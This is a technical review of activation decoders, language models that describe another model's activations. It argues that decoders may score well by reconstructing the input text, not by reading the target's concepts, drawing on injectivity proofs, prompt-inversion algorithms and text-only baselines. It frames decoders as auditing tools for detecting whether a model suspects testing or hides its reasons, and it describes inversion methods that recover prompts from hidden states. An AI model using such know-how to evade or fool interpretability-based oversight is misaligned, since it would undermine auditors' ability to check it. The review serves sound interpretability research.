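# Input reconstruction as a confound for claims that activation decoders read concepts

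## What activation decoders do and how recovered text could explain their answers

An activation decoder is a language model that receives another language model's activations and describes them in words. Researchers build decoders because activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. An auditor could use a working decoder to ask whether a model suspects it is being tested, or what goal it has adopted. However, activations usually preserve much of the model's input text. A decoder that recovers this text can answer many questions correctly without revealing anything about what the model did with it.

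A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small network processes the result, and the layer adds both outputs to the vector that came in. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, traces of the original token can persist into late layers. Attention also means that the activation at a late token can hold information about all the text before it. The model under study is the target model, and the model that puts its activations into words is the decoder, which papers also call a verbalizer, an oracle or an explainer.

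### What goes in and what comes out

The earliest of these methods need no training. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a chat model's ability to repeat or summarise a message. It runs the model on a prompt consisting of a placeholder and a request to repeat the previous message, and at an early layer replaces the placeholder's vector with an activation from a different run. The model then produces a sentence as though the activation had been the message.

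Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) generalized this operation in *Patchscopes*. The experimenter takes an activation from the target, optionally transforms it, and chooses the prompt, model, layer and position at which to insert it. The output is the text the model generates next. For example, if the prompt is "The capital of X is" and an activation from a country's name replaces the one at X, the output should be that country's capital. When the researchers decoded activations from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions were first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and only later of Alexander.

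Activations from a middle layer differ from the vectors that a model's first layers normally receive. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026; first version 2024) blame this mismatch for the brittleness of untrained decoding. They call the task of answering questions about a model's activations LatentQA. Their method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), fine-tunes a copy of the target model for this task. For each training example, they put an instruction before an ordinary request, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", and recorded the target's activations. The decoder then learned to answer the question "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". They generated 16,732 examples from personas, goals and passages of information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the generality of the learned mapping as an open problem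 for the method.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept the question-and-answer format and widened the training. An oracle's prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question in plain English, such as whether a film review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the method rescales each activation v to the length of the vector h at its placeholder and adds it to h: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖. The roughly one million training examples mix questions about system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), yes-or-no classification, and prediction of the text just before or after the activations. In the paper's opening example, the target has learned to play Taboo, giving hints for the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle names the word when given an activation from the start of the target's reply.

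Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations without being asked a specific question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give the decoder a single activation and a fixed request for a description. The decoder writes a few short passages, and a second model must then rebuild the activation from this text. They tried this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and Opus went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme.

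### Three sources for one answer

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) give a small example of the problem. A target model processes a text that mentions someone called Alice. The decoder receives the resulting activations and the question of which country Alice comes from, and it answers correctly.

The target may have learned about Alice in training and retrieved her country while processing her name, so that the activation holds the country and the decoder only has to read it off. This is the case interpretability researchers hope for. Alternatively, the activation may hold the words of the text, and the decoder may infer the country from them as any reader could, for example from an earlier mention of her Portuguese passport. Or the activation may yield little more than her name, and the decoder may supply the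 country from its own training. Decoders often combine recovered text with knowledge from their own training, and Li and colleagues present the two as a single scenario, because even a decoder trained on every fact about Alice has to recover from the activation that the text is about her.

A correct answer is consistent with every one of these accounts, and more correct answers need not help distinguish them. Let x be the input text and q the question. Let T(x, q) be the answer that the target's own knowledge supports, and D(x, q) the answer the decoder would give if it were shown the text. A decoder that reads the target's computation outputs T(x, q). A decoder that recovers x from the activation and then answers the question itself outputs D(x, q). When T and D agree, both hypotheses predict the same output with the same confidence, so observing that output doesn't change the odds between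 them, no matter how many such items are tested.

The decoder and target also usually agree, because decoders tend to be initialised as copies of the target. Pan and colleagues initialise theirs this way, as do Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Even a shared mistake is therefore weak evidence that the decoder has read the target's concept. If the target wrongly treats Alice as Spanish, its copy probably does too, so a decoder that answers "Spain" may be making the error itself rather than reading it from the activation. The recovered text need not be exact or appear as a sentence anywhere inside the decoder. The decoder's layers only need to process the activation roughly as they would have processed the words.

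Pan and colleagues ran into a version of this problem during training. They found that a decoder might "cheat" by reading the tokens of the pirate instruction directly, so for part of the data they gave it only the activations from the request that followed. This blocks the most direct form of copying, but those activations still contain information about the instruction because attention has carried it forward, and the method depends on that information.

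They also considered whether their decoder hallucinates, and replied that a hallucinating decoder could not do well on tasks with known answers. That is a good argument against the possibility that the decoder ignores its activations and makes things up, but not against the possibility that it recovers the input text. One of their tasks supplies the activations of a phrase that names an athlete, such as LeBron James, and asks which sport he plays. A decoder that recovers the name and knows that James plays basketball will answer correctly without inventing anything, but its answer will reveal nothing about the target model beyond the text it was reading.

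### Privileged information

Li and colleagues call the information worth having "privileged," a term with roots in philosophical work on what people can know about their own minds. They define information about a language model as privileged when inspecting the model's internal states reveals it and black-box methods such as prompting do not.

The definition is stricter than the Alice example suggests. If anyone can learn that Alice comes from Portugal by asking the target, her country is not privileged, even when the decoder does read it from the target's computation. A decoder can therefore outperform a reader who has only the input text without outperforming someone who can question the target. The Taboo model is a more demanding case because it was trained to withhold the word.

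The definition of the input also matters. Pan and colleagues present one case as information that nobody could determine from the inputs. In a hidden system prompt, they told the target to play Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In the conversation, the target hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fits Alan Turing equally well, and GPT-4 could not tell from the conversation which of the two it was playing. The decoder could, using only activations at the user's messages. But the system prompt came before those messages, so the target could attend to it while processing them. The decoder had information missing from the visible conversation, but this does not show that it had information missing from the target's full input, which named Shannon explicitly.

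### Four claims of rising strength

Reports that a decoder "found" a concept in an activation can mean quite different things. Suppose the target reads that Alice grew up in Lyon and then has to name the national anthem of her country. "France" appears neither in the text nor in the right answer, and a decoder applied midway produces the word "France". Someone reporting this might be claiming any of the following:

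1. An observer can recover the text from the activation, including the fact that Alice grew up in Lyon.
2. An observer can extract the concept: some procedure takes in the activation and gives out "France".
3. The target has computed the concept, meaning that its own layers have got from Lyon to France by this point.
4. The target uses the concept. France is a step on its way to the Marseillaise, and if someone replaced France with Spain in the activation, the anthem would change.

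Once the text is recoverable, extracting facts that follow from it is easy. A procedure that recovers the sentence and knows some geography will produce "France" whether or not the target had inferred it. If different inputs always gave different activations, a property called injectivity, a sufficiently powerful procedure could in principle use an input's activations to derive every fact that follows from that input. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the computation after the insertion can add information, so a successful Patchscope shows only that the answer can be extracted from the activation with the help of that later computation. Their design does guarantee that no other information from the original prompt gets in, because the inserted activation is the only link to that prompt.

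The four claims do not form a strict chain. If a target discards a sentence's wording but keeps its gist, an observer can extract France from an activation even though the sentence can no longer be recovered from it. A target may also infer something without ever using it.

Evidence that the target has computed France must depend on the target, not just on the text. Suppose two targets read the same sentence, but one has learned, falsely, that Lyon is in Belgium. A decoder that reads their computation should report Belgium for that target and France for the other, while a decoder that works from the text should report France for both, if its own geography is correct. Li and colleagues recommend tests of this general kind, on inputs where the target and decoder would give different answers (where T and D differ, in the notation above).

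Testing whether a model uses the information in an activation requires intervening on that activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the rabbit description to be about a mouse, converted the difference between the two descriptions into a change to the activation, and found that the couplet then often ended in "mouse" or "house". Even an accurate description could not have shown on its own that the model's choice of rhyme depended on the information in the activation.

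Different tasks require claims of different strength. An auditor who already has the transcript gains little from recovering it again. The auditor needs the claim about computation to say that a model privately took a scenario for a test, and the claim about use to say that this belief changed the model's behaviour.

### The same worry about probes

This worry first arose with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from an activation. Researchers have long read a high score as a sign that the representation holds the label, but a probe might instead learn the task from its own training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing for this with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and the experimenter trains the same kind of probe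 to predict it. The representation cannot contain these labels, so a probe that succeeds must be identifying the word and recalling its memorised label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High accuracy with low selectivity is weak evidence about the representation.

A probe that solves a control task recovers the word and supplies the rest from its training labels. A decoder may do much the same with Alice, but because it is a language model, it can also draw on the many facts it has already learned. Selectivity would therefore be a poor safeguard if applied unchanged to decoders. A decoder could do well on real facts and badly on random labels, and so look highly selective, just because it had learned the real facts beforehand.

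A decoder also has far more room for inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the most worrying feature of their method is that the decoder could draw conclusions that go beyond what the activation encodes. A linear probe is one simple operation, so it presumably has less capacity to do this. Pan and colleagues insert activations at the very bottom of the decoder to give it as many processing steps as possible. This helps it interpret unfamiliar vectors, but it also leaves the full depth of a language model available for working out answers. The number of activations matters too. LIT passes in the vectors for every token position at a layer, from which a lot of text could be recovered, while an NLA receives one vector at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a decoder given so little information is less able to add its own inferences than a model that can reread the whole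 context.

The question also helps the oracle answer. "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests a plausible answer without any information from the activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted descriptions.

Even without a question, a language model tends to keep talking. Chen and colleagues noticed that SelfIE might render an activation as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when the activation held only Mount Everest and the remainder was the model continuing its own sentence. They therefore score each word by how much the activation raises its probability, given the prompt and the words already generated:

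relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

After "Mount Everest is a popular", the word "tourist" is likely with or without the activation, so it scores near zero, while "Everest" scores high. The measure is a sensible way to filter out words the decoder would have produced without the activation. It cannot filter out recovered text, because a name that the decoder recovered from the input depends on the activation as much as a conclusion that the target reached by itself.

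## What theory says about activations that preserve the whole input

Input reconstruction can only explain a decoder's answers if activations keep the text that produced them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard language model with exact arithmetic, even a single activation keeps all of it. Let s be a prompt and r(s; θ) the activation that a model with weights θ computes at the prompt's last token. The theorem states that, with probability one, different prompts have different activations:

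s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The map from prompts to activations is then injective, so each activation identifies the one prompt that produced it. The theorem concerns the final layer, but it also applies to earlier layers because the first few layers of a model are a smaller model of the same kind.

### Assumptions and proof

The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chat models, in which each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. (This "decoder" is unrelated to activation decoders.) The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length must be finite, and every layer needs at least one attention head. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around each point. This rules out functions with a kink, but Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 well-known models and found that all use analytic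 functions in the relevant place. The starting weights must be drawn from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. "Probability one" refers to the random draw of the starting weights.

The proof shows that almost no choice of weights θ gives two different prompts, s and s′, the same activation. Let g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², which is zero exactly when the two activations are equal. Since g is analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, one can switch off all the layers and assign different starting vectors to the two last tokens or positions. If they differ only earlier,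 one can set a single attention head so that the last token copies information from the place where they first differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one, and since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, they also separate every pair with probability one.

The argument against collisions for random weights also applies after any finite number of training steps. A gradient step sends θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size and L is the training loss. This map can flatten a region of positive volume only where its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume, is zero. The determinant is also analytic, and it isn't zero when all the weights are zero, so it vanishes only on a set with no volume. The weights therefore still have a density after each step, as the argument requires.

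The published proof covers models that learn a separate vector for each position and are trained with plain gradient descent, including on small batches. Developers mostly train with variants of the Adam optimiser, and many current models encode position by rotating vectors, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Either difference seems unlikely to make two prompts produce the same activations, but the evidence for these models comes from experiments.

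### Distinct in principle and distinguishable in practice

The theorem guarantees that two activations differ but sets no minimum for the difference, so Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions in six models or model families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code, and compared the last-token activations of all roughly five billion pairs. No two activations came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.129 in the middle of the model. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting activations. For Gemma-3-1B, this produced more than 343 billion pairs and no collisions. The closest pairs they inspected were near-duplicates, such as two copies of a code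 snippet that differed only in trailing blank lines.

In another test, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next word was always "dog", yet the activations at the last token remained distinct, with a minimum distance of 0.733 in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. Activations can therefore carry traces of text that doesn't affect the model's next word. A decoder that mentioned one of these passages would be right about the input without identifying the reason for the prediction.

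Finite precision limits what one activation can hold. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so at 16 bits each it can store at most 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify. One activation therefore can't distinguish all possible sequences longer than about 3,900 tokens, and the model accepts prompts more than thirty times as long, so some prompts must share an activation. However, nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, and ordinary text is predictable enough to need far fewer bits per token, so prompts that a person would write need not collide. Literal losslessness is thus a property of the idealised model, and on real hardware it is an empirical question.

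Injectivity also doesn't provide a method for recovering the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues supply one, an algorithm called SIPIT, but it needs the activations at every position of a layer and the model's weights up to that layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that activation. It then fixes this token and moves to the second position, where again only one token is unknown. To choose which candidates to try first, it uses gradient descent to find an artificial token vector that brings the model closer to the observed activation, and starts with the real tokens near that vector.

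SIPIT needs at most T × N trials to recover a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of N. On 100 GPT-2 Small prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. It also tolerates errors in the activations if they are smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. It made no mistakes on 10-token prompts with versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4-bit weights.

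Recovering the prompt from the last activation alone is much harder, because there is no way to check the first token before guessing the rest. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, a 10-token prompt takes SIPIT at most about 500,000 trials, while an exhaustive search over whole prompts could take 10⁴⁷. Nikolaou and colleagues say that exact recovery from one activation is possible in principle and leave an efficient algorithm to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) mistakenly describes SIPIT as already working from a single activation. The difference matters for decoders because LIT gives its decoder every position at a layer, whereas an NLA works from one activation.

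Recognising a prompt from one activation is easier than reconstructing it. In Bell's experiments, an attacker receives the last-token activation from a single layer, with random noise added, and has to pick the right prompt from a list of candidates. Bell tried 1,536 ways of distributing the noise across directions. None both hid the prompt moderately well from an attacker who knew the distribution and kept the model's predictions moderately accurate. This suggests traces of the prompt are more robust than the smallest distances might imply, although a decoder has to produce a description without a list of candidates.

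### Recovery does not have to be exact

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied where inversion fails. Like SIPIT, their method used GPT-2 Small's weights and its activations at every position. It optimised an artificial token vector for each position, then tested the nearest real tokens. On 10-token prompts from the web, it recovered 66.9% exactly with 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. In the abstract, they attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but they also doubled the number of steps. In a separate test, 2,000 steps with only 2,000 candidates recovered about 84%. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the two methods and was at least 27 times faster.

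For activation decoders, which tokens the method gets wrong matters more than how many. It mostly failed on common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose starting vectors lie close together, and it recovered names, technical terms and digits almost perfectly. Someone who reads that Alice grew up in Lyon, with a few articles and commas missing, can still answer questions about her. Approximate recovery may therefore be enough to explain a decoder's correct answers, and the words that most questions depend on may be the easiest to recover. The study covers only one small model and very short prompts, so this pattern may not hold for larger models or longer prompts.

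Anyone with the weights can also check a recovery without knowing the original text, by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing activations. Słowikowski and Majewski found that the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones. An activation decoder performs no such check, and it can't try thousands of tokens per position. It has to turn activations into words in ordinary forward passes, using what it learned in training. This makes it similar to a trained inverter, a network that learns to predict text from activations. Researchers have also used trained inverters to answer questions. Most decoders start out as copies of the target model, which may help them interpret its activations, but they don't use the weights to run a search.

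Even when data identify a text in theory, recovering that text can be hard. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extended the injectivity result from activations to output probabilities, so in theory enough of a model's replies identify the system prompt behind them. In the paper's main test, the prompt told the model to love a certain animal, and the replies were only sequences of numbers. Seven of the eight existing search methods tested never named the animal in 20 attempts, and the eighth named it in seven. The paper's own method named it in 18. This method optimises a prompt made of vectors, prompts the model to put it into words, and keeps the wordings that best predict the data. It found prompts close in meaning to the original but did not recover the exact words.

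### Why mutual information cannot detect computation

Researchers often describe an activation as containing information about a concept. The usual measure of this is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept C and an activation h,

I(C; h) = H(C) − H(C | h)

where H(C) is the uncertainty about C beforehand and H(C | h) the uncertainty that remains once h is known. Suppose C is a property of the input text x, such as the country in which Alice grew up. For a target with fixed weights, the activation h = f(x; θ) depends on nothing except x. It therefore can't provide information about C that x lacks:

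I(C; h) ≤ I(C; x)

This is the data-processing inequality. If f is injective, x is also a function of h, so the same inequality holds in the other direction and the two sides are equal.

Suppose the text says Alice grew up in Lyon. Across many such texts, the last-token activation has exactly as much information about her country as the text does. This is true in the first layer, before the target has connected Lyon with France, and in a target that never makes the connection. Since the theorem also holds for random weights, it is true even in an untrained network. Mutual information is the same for that network as for a model that has inferred the country, so it can't be evidence that a model has inferred anything.

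Pimentel and colleagues had made this argument about probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They proposed defining probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a linguistic property. Under that definition, representations in the language models BERT and ELMo contain as much information about the property as the original sentence does. The result depended on what they called "a very mild assumption". For decoder-only transformers, the injectivity theorem establishes the invertibility that such an argument needs.

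Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, in information-theoretic terms, a probe that finds linguistic structure is no different from one that learns the task. They therefore recommended using the best probe available and not constraining it artificially. This conflicts with the reasoning behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, since Hewitt and Liang treat a probe that learns the task for itself as a problem. Pimentel and colleagues also acknowledged that their result might mean that probing is not a well-grounded enterprise.

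Nikolaou and colleagues are more optimistic, and say that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation because a probe's failure can't be due to missing information. That is correct if we ignore finite precision. But if the information is always there, a probe's success doesn't show that the model did more than preserve its input. The problem is clearer in Hu and colleagues' extension to output probabilities. If these also identify the prompt, then by this measure the model's prediction of one next word contains every concept anyone could derive from the prompt.

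### Usable information

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, argue that mutual information leaves out the limits of the observer. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but it is useless to someone who can't break the code. They therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use:

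H_V(C | h) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(C | h) that any predictor p in V can achieve

I_V(h → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | h)

Here p(C | h) is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct value given h, and H_V(C) is the lowest loss without h. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. Otherwise, processing can increase usable information. For example, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a message adds usable information but no mutual information. Similarly, a target's layers could make "France" easier to read without adding information about the text.

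A small example shows why the choice of V matters. Let a and b be independent random bits, and let C = a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. One activation stores a and b, and another stores a, b and C. Both activations determine C, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with it.

| Activation stores | Mutual information with C | Usable by a logistic decoder | Usable by a decoder that can compute XOR |
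|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| a, b, C | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A logistic decoder that receives a and b computes a score z = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b and converts it into a probability that C is 1. It needs low scores for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) and high scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the scores in each pair add up to the same total, 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, so the decoder can't lower one pair's total without lowering the other's. Because the loss is convex, it is lowest when every weight is zero and each answer has a probability of one half. The loss is then 1 bit, the same as without the activation, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. If the activation also stores C, the decoder can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by putting a large weight on that value.

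The decoder that can compute XOR gets C whether or not the activation stores it, so its success doesn't show that C was stored. The same problem affects activation decoders for any inference a language model can make itself, such as inferring France from Lyon. A weaker decoder provides better evidence that the target represents C, but not proof. If the activation stored a, b and the product ab, a logistic decoder could compute C as a + b − 2ab even though C was never stored. Even untrained networks produce many nonlinear combinations of their inputs, so it is worth running the same weak decoder on a copy of the target with random weights.

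Another way to take account of the text is to measure what the activation adds to it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes conditional usable information as the information about a property that is usable beyond what another variable provides. Hewitt and colleagues proposed measuring it with probes in 2021, under the name conditional probing. With the text as the baseline, the formula is

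I_V(h → C | x) = H_V(C | x) − H_V(C | x, h)

In practice, one trains a predictor on the text alone and another on the text and the activation, then compares their losses. For the activation that stores a, b and C, the conditional usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the logistic decoder but 0 − 0 = 0 bits for the decoder that can compute XOR. The second value is zero because that decoder can compute C from the text, even though the target also computed C and stored it in the activation. When the decoder is a capable language model, a comparison with the text can therefore miss real computation by the target if the decoder could compute the same result itself. The comparison is more informative when the target's result is too difficult for the decoder to work out from the text.

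### Information about the weights

So far the target's weights have been fixed. In that case, an unlimited observer who already has the text and knows the weights learns nothing new from the activation, because they could compute it themselves. Someone who doesn't know the weights can learn from it, because the activation depends on both x and θ. The bound then becomes

I(C; h) ≤ I(C; x, θ)

and I(C; h) can be greater than I(C; x).

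Suppose the text contains only the bit a. Someone chooses a secret bit k by coin flip and trains the target to compute C = a XOR k. Without k, the text gives no information about C, so I(C; x) = 0. If the activation stores a and C, it contains 1 bit of information about C that no decoder could have obtained from the text alone. Similarly, a decoder that recovers only the sentence about Alice can't determine whether its target places Lyon in France or in Belgium. Researchers apply this idea when they fine-tune a target on new facts and test whether a decoder can report them.

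The target's ordinary knowledge can play the same role as k if it includes Alice's country and the decoder's knowledge does not. Hidden text, such as the system prompt that named Claude Shannon in Pan and colleagues' experiment, cannot play this role because it is part of the input, which injective activations preserve.

Information about the weights may not reach the activation. The theorem compares different prompts in one model, so it doesn't imply that different weights always produce different activations. A layer's activation depends only on the weights up to that layer, so a fact that the target retrieves in a later layer can't have affected it. The decoder must also lack the fact, because a decoder copied from the target after the fine-tuning also has k and can work out C once it has recovered a.

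Even if a test of this kind succeeds, the decoder may have inferred the answer itself. An activation that stores a and k, but not C, also has 1 bit of information about C, so a decoder could compute the answer from the text and a trace of the altered weights even if the target had not combined them. Success would rule out pure paraphrase of the input, because k was not in the text, but it would not establish that the target had computed C by that point.

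### Why losslessness does not settle what decoders do

Injectivity doesn't imply that decoders paraphrase. The theorem establishes that an inverse exists, and SIPIT computes it using access and search that decoders don't have. A decoder learns from a limited number of examples and presumably learns to read whatever is easiest. The exact wording of a text may survive only in small differences between activations, while the target's conclusion may produce a large and consistent difference. In that case, "France" could be easier to read from an activation than the sentence about Lyon. How readable each is depends on the target, layer and decoder, which the theorem doesn't address.

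An activation that preserves the whole input can also contain results that the target has computed. The activation that stores a, b and C contains both the input and a computed result. A decoder that can compute XOR might read C directly or calculate it from a and b, and both methods always give the same answer on activations from ordinary runs.

An experimenter could distinguish a decoder that reads C from one that recalculates it by editing the activation so that a = 1, b = 0 and C = 0, a combination that no input produces. The first decoder would answer 0 and the second would answer 1. This is harder in a real model, because the experimenter doesn't know which directions in the activation hold C, and an edit meant to change C may also disturb the traces of a and b. The decoder might also handle an inconsistent activation differently from those it normally receives.

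## Comparing decoders with models that see only the text

Researchers can also test a decoder without editing activations, by comparing it with an input-only baseline, a language model that is given the target's input as text and asked the same question. If the baseline does as well as the decoder, the text was enough to answer the question, and the decoder's score isn't evidence that it read anything more. If the decoder does better, the activations may have given it something that the baseline couldn't work out, but the comparison may also have favoured the decoder in some other way.

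### Building the baseline

The result depends heavily on how much text the baseline sees. A baseline that sees only the words at the probed positions (those whose activations the decoder receives) is too weak, because a decoder could beat it just by recovering earlier text. A baseline that sees text from after those positions is too strong, because the later text may reveal the answer. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of probes that predict what happens later in a story, ends the text at the character where the activation was taken. It also uses the same stories and fitting procedure for both kinds of input, and counts the activations as better only if they beat two numerical summaries of the text. Even then, the researchers claim only an advantage over those summaries and the classifiers used, not that the text lacks the information.

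The choice of text-only model also affects the comparison. A copy of the target has learned the same facts as the target, while a model from another family may be better at reading comprehension but have learned different facts. Fine-tuning is harder to equalise. LIT decoders and activation oracles are trained on many questions with short answers, whereas the usual baseline is an ordinary chat model without this training. The decoder can then score higher because of habits it learned in training, such as getting to the answer quickly.

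### Six relations and two models

Li and colleagues added an input-only baseline to the kind of test Pan and colleagues had used on LIT, with questions about well-known people and things. Each item consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as the United States, its currency and the dollar. The target processes a text that mentions the subject, and the decoder has to name the object. Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, each decoding its own activations. The baseline was the same model without further training, prompted with the input text followed by the question.

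| Relation | Examples | Llama3, LIT | Llama3, Patchscopes | Llama3, text only | Ministral, LIT | Ministral, Patchscopes | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food and country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete and position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete and sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
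| Product and company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star and constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, the text-only model tied with LIT for Llama3 and beat it for Ministral, and it scored far higher than Patchscopes for both. Li and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't require privileged information. In their view, a good score can show that the target's layers kept information about the input, but not that the target added knowledge of its own.

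LIT's tie with the text-only model on Llama3 is partly a result of how the scores were averaged. LIT did better on both athlete relations, and both differences were statistically significant. These relations account for two thirds of the examples, but the average weights all six relations equally, so 36 questions about food count as much as 1,344 about playing positions. If each relation is weighted by its number of examples, LIT leads 0.71 to 0.66 on Llama3 and trails 0.66 to 0.69 on Ministral.

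However, LIT's lead may be partly due to the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens. LIT was trained to answer succinctly, while an ordinary chat model often begins with a long sentence and may not reach the answer within that limit. Li and colleagues note this disadvantage for models that work from text, and suggest that they might do better if tuned for brevity or given more room to answer.

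Patchscopes was scored more leniently. Li and colleagues inserted each activation into every layer of the decoder in turn and counted the item as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer, which allowed 32 attempts per activation for Llama3. When they inserted the activation from layer 15 only at the decoder's first layer, accuracy was between 0.06 and 0.16, depending on the relation. However, Patchscopes received only one activation, while LIT received one for every token and the baseline received the whole text.

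The Patchscopes scores were also unstable. Li and colleagues first ran the evaluations in parallel on separate GPUs. When they reran them one after another, the Llama3 average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The score for athletes' sports rose from 0.73 to 0.86, above the text-only score. The average is still well below the baseline, but differences of a few points involving Patchscopes probably mean little.

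Both decoders' scores are averages over activations from the first 15 layers, whereas the baseline runs the whole model once. This could lower the decoders' scores, because the target model may not have retrieved a fact in its earliest layers. Averaging made little difference for LIT, whose scores at layer 15 alone were within 0.02 of the averages, except on the small food relation, where the layer 15 score was lower.

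Li and colleagues also trained Ministral to decode activations from Llama3. Its accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.20, although Ministral can answer most of these questions from text. It evidently failed to recover either the subject's name or the answer from Llama3's activations. Decoders may therefore need to be copies of their targets even to recover a name.

### Why a reasoning model backtracks

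An auditor would rarely need a decoder to look up a country's currency. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the oracles released by Karvonen and colleagues on tasks closer to safety work, mostly with Qwen3-32B as the target. When an oracle recovers the text and answers from it, they call this "text inversion". They expected this because the oracle's training data included about 600,000 examples of predicting the words before or after a position.

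One test covered backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops, often with the word "Wait", and returns to an earlier step. The test used 2,000 chains of thought on arithmetic problems, from which a language model picked out about 2,300 turning points where the preceding text didn't make the reason for backtracking obvious. For example, the target model reaches a final result of −4006 and then verifies the last step again. The oracle received activations from a few tokens around the turning point and had to say whether the target model was missing information, uncertain or considering alternatives, and if so, what the information, doubt or alternatives were.

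About 230 of the 2,300 turning points (10%) produced a correct and specific answer. The researchers then removed every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 100.

This filter would probably leave some cases even if the oracle only recovered text, so the 100 that remain are not necessarily ones where it read something more. Two text-only models seldom succeed on exactly the same questions. If one of them replaced the oracle, some of its correct answers would also pass the filter, through luck or because it was better at those questions. The researchers would need to know how many pass in that comparison before they could attribute the remaining 100 to the activations. The filter also discards cases where the oracle did read the target's state but a text-only model could have guessed the same thing.

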